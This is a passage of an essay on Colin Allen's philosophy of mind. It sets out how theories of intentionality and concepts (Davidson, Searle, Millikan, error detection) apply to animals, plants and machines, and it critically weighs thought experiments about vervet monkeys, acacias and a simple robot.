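# Colin Allen on attributing minds to animals and machines

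## What intentionality is, and why Allen does not define it first

Colin Allen is a philosopher of cognitive science who chairs the philosophy department at the University of California, Santa Barbara. According to his *Biographical Sketch*, he earned a doctorate in philosophy at UCLA in 1989 and also did graduate work in computer science there as a member of the AI Lab. He co-wrote *Species of Mind* (1997), on animal cognition, with the biologist Marc Bekoff, and *Moral Machines* (2009), on teaching robots right from wrong, with Wendell Wallach.

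Much of this work bears on when an animal or a machine has mental states that are about something. Philosophers call this property "intentionality". A belief about rain has it, and so does a wish for a drink. The word misleads newcomers because "intentional" means "on purpose" in everyday English. An intention to catch a bus has intentionality because it is about a bus, but beliefs and memories that involve no purpose have it too.

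Allen (2001) argues that cognitive scientists should study intentionality by comparing humans, other animals and computers, and should not wait for a definition. He took up the question for CACS 92, a 1992 summer school on comparative approaches to cognitive science. MIT Press published the chapter, *Intentionality*, in 1995, and the version cited here is the copy on his website.

### From unicorns to planets

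The modern discussion of intentionality goes back to the philosopher Franz Brentano, who revived a medieval idea. A person can want to ride a unicorn even though none exist, because wanting and believing, unlike riding, kicking or eating, don't require an object that exists. Brentano concluded that only mental phenomena have this feature, and that it separates the mind from everything else. He described it as "direction upon an object", but that description is no help in checking whether a particular state has it.

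In 1957 Roderick Chisholm tried to supply the check by looking at sentences instead of minds. In most sentences, replacing a name with another phrase for the same thing doesn't change whether the sentence is true. Margaret Thatcher was the first female British prime minister, so if "Margaret Thatcher fell from power" is true, then "the first female British prime minister fell from power" is also true. This can fail when "John believes that" is added in front, because John may not know that Thatcher was the first, and so may believe one sentence but not the other. Chisholm identified sentences of this kind by failure of substitution and two other logical tests, and proposed that we need them to describe minds but not to describe anything else.

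W. V. O. Quine gave a counterexample to the test. When Allen wrote, astronomers counted nine planets, and the sentence "nine is necessarily greater than seven" is true. Replacing "nine" with "the number of planets" makes it false, because there could have been seven or fewer planets. The example also works with the current count of eight. Substitution therefore fails in a sentence that isn't about anyone's mind. Chisholm came to accept that the test was inadequate, though Allen notes that some philosophers still hope to explain the counterexamples away.

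### Two arguments from a definition

Philosophers judged who has intentionality even though they had no test for it. They usually started from a conception of intentionality and then worked out whether animals or computers fit it.

Donald Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) that a creature without language has no beliefs. To believe something is to take it as true, and a creature can do that only if it understands that it might be wrong. It must therefore have the concept of a belief, of something that may or may not match the facts. Davidson held that this concept has its role in interpreting speech, where a listener must attribute beliefs to the speaker, some of them mistaken, to make sense of the words. A dog does not interpret anyone's speech, so on this argument it has no concept of belief and therefore no beliefs.

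In the same essay, Davidson also argues that a belief gets its subject matter from the other beliefs around it. Stich (1979) quotes the passage at length in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* Some ancient people supposedly thought the earth was flat, but if they knew nothing of a solar system or of a large hot star at its center, it is unclear whether their belief was about this earth. Davidson needed only that doubt for his argument, and a dog has far fewer surrounding beliefs than any ancient person did.

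For lack of space, Allen does not try to refute Davidson, and he treats language as one criterion among several for comparing creatures. Adina Roskies (2015) later replied to Davidson directly in *Davidson on Believers*. She distinguishes several possible meanings of "concept of belief" and argues, partly from developmental and comparative psychology, that Davidson's argument is unsound on each of them. On her account, its premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning between them, and then the conclusion does not follow. If she is right, evidence about infants and animals has helped to answer a question that Davidson treated as conceptual, much as Allen's approach would lead one to expect.

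In a 1980 paper, John Searle argued that running a computer program cannot by itself amount to understanding. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book, matching incoming Chinese characters to outgoing ones by their shapes. If the rules are good enough, people outside take the answers for a native speaker's, and the room passes the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether its conversation passes for a person's. The person inside has everything the program supplies but still understands no Chinese. A better program would not change this, because it would only be a longer rule book. On Searle's view, the symbols in a computer have derived intentionality. Like words on a page, they are about something only because their makers or users give them meaning, whereas human thoughts are about things in their own right.

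Allen objects that Searle rejects every form of the Turing test as evidence, and that he ties intentionality to the biochemistry of brains without explaining which chemistry matters or why. On Searle's view, nothing an AI system did could count as evidence that it has intentionality, so experiments could not settle the question. Searle could accept that, since a claim may be true even if no behavioral test can confirm it. Allen also points out that some philosophers have criticized Searle's contrast. Daniel Dennett, for example, argued that human intentionality is itself derived from the body's role as a survival machine for its genes. Allen still advises scientists not to ignore Searle, because arguments like his affect which projects get funded and which papers get published.

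### Gold before atomic theory

Allen first replies to both arguments that an argument from a definition shows, at most, that animals or computers lack what the definition describes. A later science of the mind may use a different conception, and the argument would not apply to it. But he allows that some features may be so central that a theory without them would use the same word for a different thing, as modern physicists did when they took over the ancient Greek term "atom". He suggests that one such feature is content, meaning that a belief is always a belief that something is the case.

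He then disputes the assumption, common among behavioral scientists, that researchers must rigorously define something before they can study it. Early chemists, for example, recognized gold by its density, hardness, color and reactivity. These properties were good enough for sorting specimens but would have made a bad definition. For all the chemists knew, gold came in more than one form, as carbon does, and defining it by surface properties would have ruled that out without investigation. Comparing many specimens eventually led chemists to atomic structure, and they revised their concept of gold to include it.

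Allen wants to use philosophical theories the way color and density were used. A researcher can pick a theory, use it to sort people, animals and machines, and then look for something the selected cases share that a scientific theory could build on. The researcher may then drop some cases and add others. If the cases turn out to be too varied for any theory to cover, scientists should give up the concept. The researcher can do this without accepting the philosopher's other views. Disagreement among philosophers even helps, because each theory suggests different comparisons. Allen tries out three accounts of representation in this way.

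Allen and Bekoff (1994) had made a similar case about animal play in *Intentionality, Social Play, and Definition*. They compare the demand for a prior definition to the puzzle in Plato's *Meno* that a man cannot search for what he does not know, since he would not know what to look for. They accept "working definitions", rough guides to the examples worth examining, which later results may overturn, and argue that rigor comes from careful experiments on those examples.

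But chemists had coins and rings that everybody accepted as gold, and their doubts concerned the odd specimen. Human cases of intentionality come closest to general acceptance, and some philosophers dispute even those. Humans also have language, a particular brain chemistry, an evolutionary history and the capacity to doubt their own eyes, so studying humans alone cannot reveal which of these matters. Animals and machines that have only some of these features would be more informative, but whether they have intentionality is in dispute. By contrast, Allen and Bekoff report wide agreement among biologists that many mammals and some birds play, despite the difficulty of defining play. They also concede that a researcher needs a theory of what counts as evidence of intentionality to treat a play signal as such evidence. People who disagree about how to define intentionality will probably disagree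 about that theory too.

The analogy therefore supports the modest claim that research can begin without a definition and that its results can decide which categories are worth keeping. No philosopher could have worked out in advance that gold and carbon would serve chemistry better than earth, air, fire and water. But the analogy gives no reason to expect the research to end in agreement. Searle could admit that a category covering people, apes and certain computers yields excellent theories and still deny that the computers understand anything, whereas nobody has a comparable reason to deny that a metal with the right atoms is gold.

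### A dog, a squirrel and a cigarette

Because Allen treats content as central, he has to answer critics who doubt that anyone can state the content of an animal's belief. A dog, Fido, chases a squirrel to a tree. The sentence "Fido believes that a squirrel ran up the tree" uses the human word "squirrel", which has associations, such as the squirrel's kinship with rats, that mean nothing to a dog. Dennett, Stephen Stich and Alexander Rosenberg all used such examples to question whether attributions of this kind (claims that a given animal or machine has a given mental state) have any scientific value. Allen replies that good data on what dogs and humans can tell apart would let a researcher state explicitly which associations don't apply. The description might be long-winded, but he sees no reason in principle why it should fail.

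Stich had already argued in 1979 that more data would not help people state what an animal believes. His example is Fido, a dog who loves bones. Suppose psychologists eventually find a set of shapes, textures and organic molecules such that Fido gives his bone response when and only when an object has them all. "There is a bone in front of me" would still misstate his belief, because he knows nothing of what bones do in a body and cannot tell a real one from a good fake. A sentence listing the molecules would be worse, since only someone who knows chemistry could believe it. Stich concludes that people can state a creature's belief only if the creature shares a large part of their own beliefs on the subject, and research on Fido will not give him those beliefs.

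Allen and Bekoff have a partial answer, directed at Rosenberg, who had asked whether a cat has the concept of *Mus musculus*, the house mouse in Linnaeus's classification. They point out that people before Linnaeus lacked that concept too, but certainly had some concept of a mouse. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that animals have no concepts, but Stich was willing to grant Fido a concept for the sake of argument; he denied that anybody could express it in a sentence.

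Allen's procedure improves on the chemical list because it starts from a word of roughly the right kind and cancels what does not apply. A scientist could use the result to predict what Fido will mistake for a squirrel and what he will ignore, and that may be all a scientist needs. But the more the scientist cancels, the less the word "squirrel" contributes. Stich expected a scientific psychology to keep states that work like beliefs but strip away their content. Allen cannot do the same without giving up the one feature he had marked as central.

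The other objection is that observers infer beliefs from actions and then use those beliefs to explain the same actions. If the only evidence that Joe expects rain is that he is carrying an umbrella, his expectation cannot explain why he is carrying it. Allen answers that there is usually other evidence, such as Joe warning his friends and putting his houseplants out in the yard. Rosenberg made the problem harder by describing a man who lights a cigarette because he believes that the theory of relativity is false. This is possible if the man also believes that someone is asking him whether the theory is true and that lighting up means "no" in the questioner's language. With enough extra beliefs, any belief can explain any action, and Rosenberg thought that predictions from beliefs rest on guesswork.

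Allen agrees that the case is possible but denies that one lit cigarette would be good evidence for it. Only a creature with certain abilities could hold that belief about signaling, and only particular experiences would lead it to do so. Evidence that either is missing gives an observer grounds to set the belief aside. For the smoker, nearly all the useful evidence concerns experience, because any adult human has the abilities. Studies of the senses and nervous system are more useful for animals, since they show which features of its surroundings an animal can respond to at all. Such evidence is better for excluding beliefs than for choosing among those that remain, and no animal gives the spoken warnings that helped with Joe. The charge of mere guesswork therefore fails, but Rosenberg's milder complaint that these explanations stay seriously incomplete is harder to answer.

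### From gold to fish

In *On (not) defining cognition*, published twenty-two years after the chapter, Allen (2017) returns to the subject of definitions, now for the broader term "cognition". He opposes philosophers who look for a "mark of the cognitive", a feature that all cognitive processes have and nothing else does. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa had proposed representations with non-derived content as this mark. Allen objects that the distinction between derived and non-derived content has no status in the science and seems to stem from introspection. He briefly returns to the example of gold, noting that people learned a great deal from samples of soft, yellow metal without first defining "soft", "yellow" or "metal".

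His other examples differ from gold. Fish turned out to have no hidden nature, and they do not form a complete branch of the evolutionary tree, but this has not hindered ichthyologists. Marine mammalogists study porpoises alongside polar bears and see no need to look for the essence of a marine mammal. This is a change from the chapter, where Allen left open whether research would refine intentionality into a useful scientific concept. By 2017 he holds that "cognition" is too general to be worth defining precisely, and that even a definition found after the research would usually have little theoretical importance. He and Bekoff had once proposed to study play as a candidate natural kind, a category that exists in nature. He now doubts that settling whether something is a natural kind helps the scientists who study it very much.

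Allen argues that the useful work concerns particular capacities such as memory, learning and decision making. He describes a 1972 experiment in which Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland studied how *Salmonella* bacteria swim toward a chemical that attracts them. A bacterium is too small to detect the difference in concentration between one side of its body and the other. Macnab and Koshland raised the concentration everywhere at once. Tumbling bacteria switched to directed swimming, but in different directions, depending on how each had just been moving. The bacteria were evidently comparing the present concentration with an earlier one. Macnab and Koshland put "memory" in scare quotes. Later biologists dropped the quotation marks, and one group justified the word by linking the behavior of another bacterium to the dynamics of other systems with memory. Allen thinks the word is appropriate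 because of that kind of connection, and that deciding whether bacteria are "cognitive" would add nothing.

Allen calls his position "relaxed pluralism". Under it, researchers may choose different things to study, even when their choices imply conflicting verdicts on particular cases, so long as they build rigorous models where they can. He accepts that a pluralist must explain why these different ways of dividing the subject hold together, but leaves most of that task for another occasion.

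One objection is that philosophers will have the same dispute over narrower terms. Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man who relies on a notebook where others rely on memory, and philosophers can argue about whether the notebook is memory as easily as about whether it is cognition. Allen would count the shift to narrower terms as progress, because researchers could then ask whether the same tested models explain both Otto and a person who simply remembers. Some evidence counts against his view that nothing of substance depends on the general term "cognition". Akagi (2017), in *Rethinking the problem of cognition*, traces the perceived need for an account of cognition to decades of controversy among cognitive scientists themselves, including controversy over plants and microbes.

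Intentionality fits this scheme less easily than memory does. Psychologists have models of memory and tasks that measure it, but they have neither for intentionality, and Allen does not include it in his lists of specific capacities. To study it his way, researchers have to find narrower abilities that could stand in for it and that an experiment could detect.

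## Three accounts of representation, applied to thermostats, trees and monkeys

Allen begins the search for such abilities with representation, because psychologists, ethologists and computer scientists all use the term. In its basic sense, a representation is a structure whose features map onto features of something else. For example, waves near a beach push the sand into ridges, and the direction of the ridges maps onto the average direction of the waves. The ridges even carry information about the waves, in the mathematical sense that Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver defined. But Allen says there is no need to think of the ocean floor as a cognitive device. Intentionality must require more than a mapping, and he considers three suggestions for what to add.

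### The coil and the casing

The psychologist Herbert Roitblat divided a representation into four parts: what it represents, the rules of the mapping, the physical material, and the tasks for which a system uses it. Sand ripples have the first three parts, but no system uses them. Allen therefore first suggests that a representation is intentional if a system uses it to control its own behavior.

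In a traditional thermostat, the tension of a metal coil changes with the temperature of the room and switches the furnace on and off. The plastic casing expands and contracts with the temperature, so it maps the temperature too, but its expansion doesn't affect the furnace. On the control account, of the two, only the coil's tension is about the temperature.

To apply this account, a researcher must find out what causes what inside the system. With a thermostat, they could clamp the casing and see the furnace switch as usual, then bend the coil and see the furnace respond. For an animal, the comparable evidence comes from studies of the nervous system. The system's material and origin don't matter, so machines qualify easily, since many have internal states that track their surroundings and guide their behavior.

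The computer scientist John McCarthy welcomed this result. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he defended attributing mental qualities to a machine when this helps people understand, predict, repair or improve it. He held that a thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, or that it is all right. He also thought that such attributions are most useful when people know little about how a machine works, whereas the workings of thermostats are well understood. Searle rejected any comparison with human beliefs, and Allen does not try to settle the dispute.

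Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter condition for talk of beliefs. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those episodes. In all of them, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat fails this condition because the tension of one coil explains every time the furnace switches on or off. Someone could accept Bennett's condition and still hold that the coil's tension is about the temperature. But a state can be about something without being a belief, so the control account would then establish much less than McCarthy wanted.

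### Bees, acacias and an accidental double

On the philosopher Ruth Millikan's historical account, by contrast, a representation is intentional if similar mappings helped ancestral systems survive. Features of a honeybee's dance map the location of nectar. That mapping made the dance useful to earlier bees, so today's dances are about nectar. Sand ripples don't qualify, because mapping the waves never helped earlier ripples. Mann and Pain similarly distinguish natural covariance from a mapping defined by a function. In *Representation, evolution, and embodiment*, Anderson combines history with control by deriving a representation's content from its evolved function of guiding action.

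Allen's more surprising example is the African acacia. When kudu antelope browse on one, the tree raises the tannin in its leaves to a level that can kill them. It also releases ethylene gas, which causes acacias up to 50 yards downwind to increase their own tannin within five to ten minutes. The zoologist Wouter Van Hoven discovered this after about 3,000 kudu had suddenly died. According to Science Frontiers (1991), free-ranging antelope can always find acacias that the gas has not reached, but on some South African game ranges they had to eat high-tannin leaves.

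On Millikan's account, Allen writes, the acacia's ethylene has intentionality because it historically prepared downwind trees for browsing animals. Trees presumably have no minds, so intentionality would no longer be the mark of the mental, as Brentano thought it was, and having it would not make the tree a thinker. One challenge to the idea that plants are cognitive, which Lee describes in *What is cognitive about 'plant cognition'?*, is that they do not seem to compute with representations whose content is their own. On Millikan's account, the acacia could have representations with such content without computing with them.

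Allen called the adaptive value of the gas obvious, but he was relying on a magazine report, and later plant research makes it less obvious. *Effect of Higher Ethylene Levels Emitted by Shade-Avoider Plants on Neighboring Seedlings* (2024) reports that nobody had previously shown that ethylene emitted by a plant, rather than supplied by experimenters, can affect neighboring plants. The study provides evidence that it can, though in plants responding to shade, not to browsing.

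Even if neighbors respond, the gas may not have evolved to warn them. The review *Green Leaf Volatiles* (2013) notes that nobody had proved that a plant benefits when its neighbors pick up its airborne chemicals, which is why biologists call the neighbors "eavesdroppers". *Theoretical analyses for the evolution of biogenic volatile organic compounds* (2024) presents a mathematical model in which plants evolve to emit these chemicals only if they carry signals between parts of the same plant. A plant could still benefit from warning its neighbors if they are relatives, a possibility that *How (not) to Talk to a Plant* (2024) raises for some species.

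This affects the verdict because Millikan's full theory requires the producer and user of a signal to cooperate. If acacias evolved to release ethylene as a warning to their own branches, a tree downwind only exploits it. In *A Consumer-Based Teleosemantics for Animal Signals*, Stegmann (2009) argues that many animal signals lack the cooperation Millikan requires, so her theory cannot explain their content. To settle the acacia case, a biologist would need to know what the gas did for earlier trees, which is much harder to find out than what it does now.

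Millikan's reliance on history also has a strange consequence. Suppose that randomly moving molecules came together as an exact physical copy of a living person. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan quotes her own 1984 verdict that the copy would have no beliefs, hopes or fears, because its evolutionary history would be wrong. She also quotes a 1987 passage in which Davidson says that such a replica of himself could not recognize his friends, since it had never known anything in the first place. His reason is the replica's lack of a personal past, rather than its lack of ancestry. Allen notes that on Millikan's account the copy might still be conscious. In *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, Ryder reports informally surveying colleagues who favor naturalistic theories of mind and finding that this case was the most important factor keeping them from accepting accounts like Millikan's.

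Millikan defines a bodily organ's "proper function" roughly as something its ancestors did that helped spread the genes responsible for it. Machines have no genes, but she extends the definition to learned behavior, customs, words and artifacts. A thermostat's coil could have a function because manufacturers kept copying a design that tracked the temperature. That history depends on people's purposes, however, so Searle could say that the coil has only derived intentionality. A machine that learns by trial and error is a better candidate because it keeps a connection that worked in its own past, although a person usually decided what would count as working. In both cases, an engineer would need records of how the machine came to be built or trained, because inspecting the finished machine would not be enough to reach a verdict.

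### Doubting a reading

Allen's remaining suggestion is that a representation is intentional if the system can distinguish what it represents from how things are. The thermostat cannot do this. If someone twists the coil by hand, the furnace comes on just as it would in a cold room, and the device does not detect the difference. People can treat their own perceptions as misleading and check them by touching an object or looking again. Allen suggests that the human brain produces a model of the world and tests perceptions against it. When he wrote the chapter, he knew of no attempt to give a machine this capability.

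A researcher can look for error detection by presenting an animal or a machine with a misleading appearance and watching whether it corrects itself. Allen also wants to know how many kinds of appearance the animal or machine can doubt, so the result can be a matter of degree.

Allen uses this idea to make sense of Searle's claim that intentionality requires "some awareness of the causal relation between the symbol and the referent". Searle did not make clear what this awareness was. Allen proposes asking what leads people to credit one another with it, then looking for the same capacities in animals and trying to build them into computers. He believes one such capacity is skepticism about sensory information, which experimenters can test for. But he has not shown that having these capacities is the same as having the awareness Searle required. Searle would have no reason to accept them as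 a substitute, since a program that checks its inputs is still a program, and he denied that running any program amounts to understanding.

His animal example comes from a 1989 study of vervet monkeys by Keddy-Hector, Seyfarth and Raleigh. They isolated a low-ranking male with an infant while the infant's mother sat behind clear glass, a metal sheet or a one-way mirror. Males were less aggressive toward the infant when they could see the mother through the glass than when the metal or the mirror hid her, although she could see them through the mirror. After the researchers released the mothers, the mothers' aggression toward the males correlated with what they had seen through the glass or the mirror. A male who behaved as if the mirror blocked the mother's view could therefore face aggression from her later.

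Keddy-Hector added in conversation that after males had been caged with the one-way mirror a few times, they spent longer examining it than attending to the infant. Allen presents this as an anecdote, but he finds it suggestive because the males seem to distinguish between being unwatched and only appearing to be. If they do, an observer has some reason to explain their behavior by a belief about whether a female is watching, which somewhat weakens Rosenberg's charge of guesswork.

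Simpler explanations are available, though. A male may inspect a mirror because he sees a monkey in it. Or he may have learned that females attack him after he has been near a shiny panel, without realizing that someone was behind it. Researchers could give other males an ordinary mirror, with nobody behind it and no attack afterward. If those males inspected it just as much, the anecdote would be no evidence that vervets doubt what they see.

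### One robot, several verdicts

Suppose a small wheeled robot shines an infrared beam ahead of it. A nearby wall reflects more of the beam, which raises the voltage in a sensor and makes the robot turn away. Nobody planned this. A hobbyist soldered a wire in the wrong place, and the robot is making its first trip across the floor.

On the control account, the voltage is about how near walls are, because it maps that distance and steers the wheels. On Millikan's account, it is not about walls, because nobody designed the link between voltage and turning, and that link never helped any earlier robot. The robot also fails the error-detection test, because it swerves away from a nonexistent wall every time sunlight hits its sensor.

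If the hobbyist likes the result and builds copies, the copies have their wiring because it kept an earlier robot off the walls. This gives them the kind of history Millikan requires, even though they are physically identical to the original. The hobbyist could instead add a bumper to the original and program the robot to creep forward after each reading and discard the reading if the bumper touches nothing. That robot can detect one kind of error, but it still has no relevant history.

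A robot can pass Allen's test simply by having a bumper, although he meant the test to be more demanding than the control account, and few people would say that a bumper gives a robot beliefs. His interest in the range of appearances a system can doubt helps distinguish the robot, which can question one kind of reading in one way, from a person, who can question a great many. But he does not say how wide the range has to be.

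### Why Allen does not choose

Allen does not offer any of these suggestions as a full analysis of intentionality. He thinks scientists should judge them by trying them out, and he doubts that there is a single correct basis for comparing minds. For example, he was just as likely to end the sentence he was typing with a period whether he had led a normal life or had come together by accident two seconds earlier. Scientists may therefore have little use for history if they only want to predict behavior, but they may need it to explain why the behavior exists.

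Allen and Bekoff similarly decided that biology has a role for both Millikan's notion of function, which depends on natural selection, and Robert Cummins's, which depends on how the parts of a complex system interact. They had earlier left the tension between the two notions unresolved.

In *A Tale of Two Froggies* (2001), Allen finds the same variety in studies of animal communication. Kanzi, a bonobo, put a hammer in the refrigerator when told to, although he had never heard that exact instruction. Researchers explain this by what he had learned from instructions such as "put the cup in the refrigerator". Ethologists who study alarm calls ask instead what the calls do for a species. They interpret certain calls of vervets and chickens as "avian predator present", though vervets partly learn theirs and chickens' calls may be more fixed. Both species give the call only when companions who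 could benefit are nearby, yet ethologists do not take the call to mean that companions are present. Allen concludes that these scientists distinguish what a call is about from the conditions that produce it or make it useful. He suggests that rival theories of content may be complementary, because some explain how a signal came to be linked to a behavior and others explain what an animal does from moment to moment.

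Allen still doesn't say whether the robot's voltage is really about walls. He replies that the question presupposes one correct standard, and that different sciences with different purposes can use different notions. This is reasonable for the robot, because an engineer predicting its next turn and a historian tracing its design can give different verdicts without disagreeing about any fact. The reply is harder to accept for the accidental double, because most people would say that he either hopes to get home tonight or does not, whatever scientists want to explain. It also weakens the comparison with gold, where chemists ended up with one standard. Allen's chapter leaves room for either several standards or one, since he also suggests that investigating conflicting schemes might hasten convergence on a more useful one.

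Allen's way of judging theories is also slow. He holds that a theory of content succeeds or fails with the sciences that adopt it, over whole research programs, and that no single experiment can settle the matter. Frogs flick their tongues at lead pellets as well as flies, and philosophers have argued over whether the signal from eye to brain means "food" or "food or pellet". Allen points out that no scientific controversy depends on the answer, and advises philosophers to look elsewhere. That advice is sensible for frogs, but by the same reasoning, a question about what a machine believes could stay open until a science had a use for the answer.

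## Evidence from behaviour: concepts, self-correction and patterns of error

One narrower ability that Allen tried to make testable is having a concept. A dog that believes a squirrel ran up a tree presumably has some concept of a tree. Psychologists tested for concepts by rewarding animals for sorting pictures correctly. In *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals* (1991), Allen and the zoologist Marc Hauser argue that correct sorting is not enough to show that an animal has a concept. They chose death as their main example because so many species have to deal with it.

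### Pigeons, car parts and dead ants

In 1976 Richard Herrnstein and colleagues trained pigeons to peck differently depending on whether a picture showed a tree. They ran similar experiments with pictures of water and of a particular person. Some of the tree pictures were hard because they showed only part of a tree or a tree in the distance, and some of the pictures without trees showed similar-looking things, such as celery or a vine climbing a wall. No simple visual feature separated the two groups, but the pigeons still told them apart. Other researchers widely cited this as proof that pigeons have concepts. Herrnstein's team had used the word in their title but otherwise applied it only to humans.

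Allen and Hauser compare the pigeons to someone who learns to pick distributors out of a pile of car engine parts. Distributors share a family resemblance, so a person can do this by shape without knowing what a distributor does. Someone who knows its function can also recognize an oddly shaped distributor and reject a part that merely looks like one. Allen and Hauser therefore distinguish recognizing an X from recognizing something *as* an X. An animal that recognizes something as an X needs a representation of X that is separate from the sights and smells by which it finds Xs. They leave aside concepts such as "red", which are closer to perception. They argue only that the sorting experiments do not show that pigeons have concepts, not that pigeons lack them.

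Ants are their clearest case of recognition without a concept. When a worker of the species *Pogonomyrmex barbatus* finds a nestmate that has been dead for a day or more, she carries it to the refuse pile. The biologist E. O. Wilson reported that workers do the same with almost anything dabbed with oleic acid, even living nestmates. Corpses give off this chemical, and in an ordinary nest only dead ants smell of it. The ants can therefore pick out the dead, but nothing suggests that they represent them as dead.

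People rely on signs of death too, and a drug that suppresses breathing and pulse can fool them. The difference is that they revise which signs they trust. Since cardiopulmonary resuscitation was introduced, people no longer treat a missing pulse as proof of death, and someone fooled once by such a drug will be more careful next time. Allen and Hauser take this flexibility to show that people represent death separately from the evidence for it.

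Resemblance to human behaviour is a poor guide to what an animal thinks or feels. Baboon mothers carry a dead infant for days, walking on three legs, and look back at the body when they leave it. This looks like grief, but ants clearing out corpses also resemble people burying their dead, and removal and burial may both help to control disease.

### A dead infant's call

Allen and Hauser describe two experiments that could show whether an animal has a concept of death. They present both as thought experiments and did not carry them out.

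In one of them, researchers play a recording of an infant vervet's distress call to its mother some days after the infant has died. Vervet mothers know their own infants' calls, and other females who hear a call look toward that infant's mother. If the mother just looks toward the speaker as usual, the researchers would learn little. She might instead become agitated and search, either because she thinks the infant is nearby or because the call surprises her. A comparison could help separate these explanations. If a leopard took the infant, a mother who saw it happen should be startled by the call, while a female who noticed only that the infant was gone might not be.

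The mother might also do nothing, and Allen and Hauser find this result the most interesting. Young vervets are rarely away from the group for more than an hour or two. A mother who thought her infant was missing should search when she hears it, so failing to respond would suggest that she takes the loss as final. But they admit that a lack of response is hard to interpret. She may not have heard the call, may have taken it for another infant's, or may have gradually stopped responding because the calls no longer led to anything. Allen and Hauser assume that the change would be too quick for this last explanation, and cite unpublished data of Hauser's in support.

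Their other experiment would work with many species. Researchers drug an animal so that it seems dead, let its companions react, and let it revive in front of them. Later they drug the same animal again, and then a different one. If the companions react the same way every time, they apparently do not distinguish death from its outward signs. The best evidence of a concept of death would be if they became more cautious in both later trials but still reacted normally after seeing an animal killed. If they grew cautious only about the first animal, they might have no general concept of death, or they might have one and think that this individual is faking.

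Even the best result would allow a simpler explanation. An animal could learn that limp companions sometimes get up and that bloody ones don't, without representing anything beyond limpness and blood. Allen and Hauser expect a concept to connect many kinds of evidence with many kinds of response, so they could answer by testing more of both. The case for a concept would then depend on how many separate rules the simpler explanation needed. They also say that the experiments would establish only whether an animal has something that works like a concept, not exactly what that concept is.

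### What the animal would have done

Allen and Hauser set their experiments in the wild because captive animals' responses are often hard to interpret. Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson gave a reason for preferring the laboratory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* quotes their 1990 argument that to identify the mental states behind an action, a researcher must determine "what the animal would have done if its circumstances had been different". Suppose a rat runs to a corner where there is food. If it runs because it wants the food and believes that running will get it, it should stop once it is full or once running no longer works. An experimenter can arrange both changes, but someone watching wild rats may never see either.

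Allen and Bekoff replied in 1995, and Heyes and Dickinson responded. In *Species of Mind*, Allen and Bekoff hold that science is unlikely to reach animal minds "at any single point" and that many methods will be useful. Researchers still need to know what an animal would have done in different circumstances. The playback and drug experiments meet this need in part, since they change an animal's circumstances without taking it out of its habitat. But Allen and Hauser ruled out, mainly on ethical grounds, an obvious control: removing living infants from wild groups. Field experiments will therefore often leave open alternative explanations that a laboratory experiment could exclude.

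Laboratory tests have the opposite problem, because an animal may fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, describe a test in which dogs had to follow a reward after an experimenter hid it in a container and moved the container behind a screen. The dogs did badly, and early researchers concluded that they could not track hidden objects. Later work found that the container was distracting them, and several other measures now suggest that dogs do have the ability. Likewise, a rat that kept running after running stopped working might have held a belief but been slow to give it up in such odd conditions.

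### Catching its own mistakes

Allen (1999), in *Animal Concepts Revisited*, turned the idea behind the drug experiment into a general proposal. It is reasonable, he argues, to attribute a concept of X to an animal if the animal:

- systematically tells some Xs from some things that are not Xs;
- can detect some of its own mistakes in doing so;
- can learn to tell them apart better because it detects those mistakes.

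The pigeons met only the requirement to discriminate. To notice a mistake, Allen reasons, an animal must compare its present perception with an internal standard that represents the world independently of that perception. He considers it reasonable to call such a representation a concept. Researchers can look for this kind of self-monitoring in animals without language, although Allen acknowledged that they had not yet studied it thoroughly.

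Evidence that animals detect their own errors is hard to get, as young vervets show. They sometimes give an alarm call for the wrong animal, and they make fewer such mistakes as they grow up. But improvement alone does not show that they detect their errors. If adults ignore the false alarms and join in with the correct ones, the adults may be correcting them. To show that a young monkey had detected its own error, a researcher would have to observe it breaking off a call, or looking again, before any other monkey had reacted.

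Allen presents the proposal as an empirical approach, but a critic can object that its central claim is conceptual. Experiments can establish whether an animal meets each requirement, but not whether meeting them all justifies crediting it with a concept. Davidson could accept every experimental result and still say that a creature without language can correct itself but has no concepts.

Allen defends his requirements as grounds for attributing a concept, not as a definition of one. He compares them to blood on someone's socks, which can be good grounds for thinking that he is a murderer, although bloody socks are neither necessary nor sufficient for murder. The comparison gives Allen limited support, because detectives know what murder is and have confirmed many cases by other means, so they can check how often bloody socks lead to the right person. Nobody has a list of animals already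 known to have concepts, so self-correction cannot be checked in this way. Allen also makes a stronger claim than the comparison supports when he argues that *only* an internal representation of this kind can explain error detection.

The objection is therefore correct about the step from self-correction to concepts, but the proposal can still be tested. If self-correction and the abilities that Allen and Hauser described all depend on a representation separate from perception, they should tend to occur together. An animal that corrects its own mistakes about predators should also recognize a predator from new kinds of evidence and use that information in new situations. If researchers regularly found some of these abilities without the others, there would be little reason to group them under one word. Allen thought chemists had treated the color and density of gold in the same way. Such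 a test would not persuade Davidson, but a psychologist could use it to decide whether to keep the category.

The claim that only an internal representation could explain error detection is easier to attack. The wheeled robot with the bumper already discards some false readings. If it also raised its threshold slightly after each one, sunlight would cause fewer false readings, and the robot would meet all three requirements. Yet it would only be comparing one sensor with another, which hardly amounts to having a concept of a wall. Allen could reply that grounds for an attribution can be overridden, as an alibi overrides the evidence of bloody socks, and that the robot's wiring diagram overrides them here. But then behavior alone has not settled the question, and no one has a wiring diagram for most animals.

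### Errors instead of scores

Allen later co-wrote *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* (Taylor, Bastos and colleagues, 2022), which starts from the "many-to-one mapping problem": several different mental processes can produce the same behavior. "Success testing", or checking whether an animal or machine solves a task, therefore reveals little about how it does so. The paper recommends "signature testing", or looking for the characteristic errors, biases and limits of a process.

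The horse Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, but he was picking up cues his owner gave unconsciously. His correct answers fitted either explanation, but the two explanations predict different mistakes. A horse that calculates should do worse as the sums get harder, while a horse that reads cues should do worse when his questioner doesn't know the answer.

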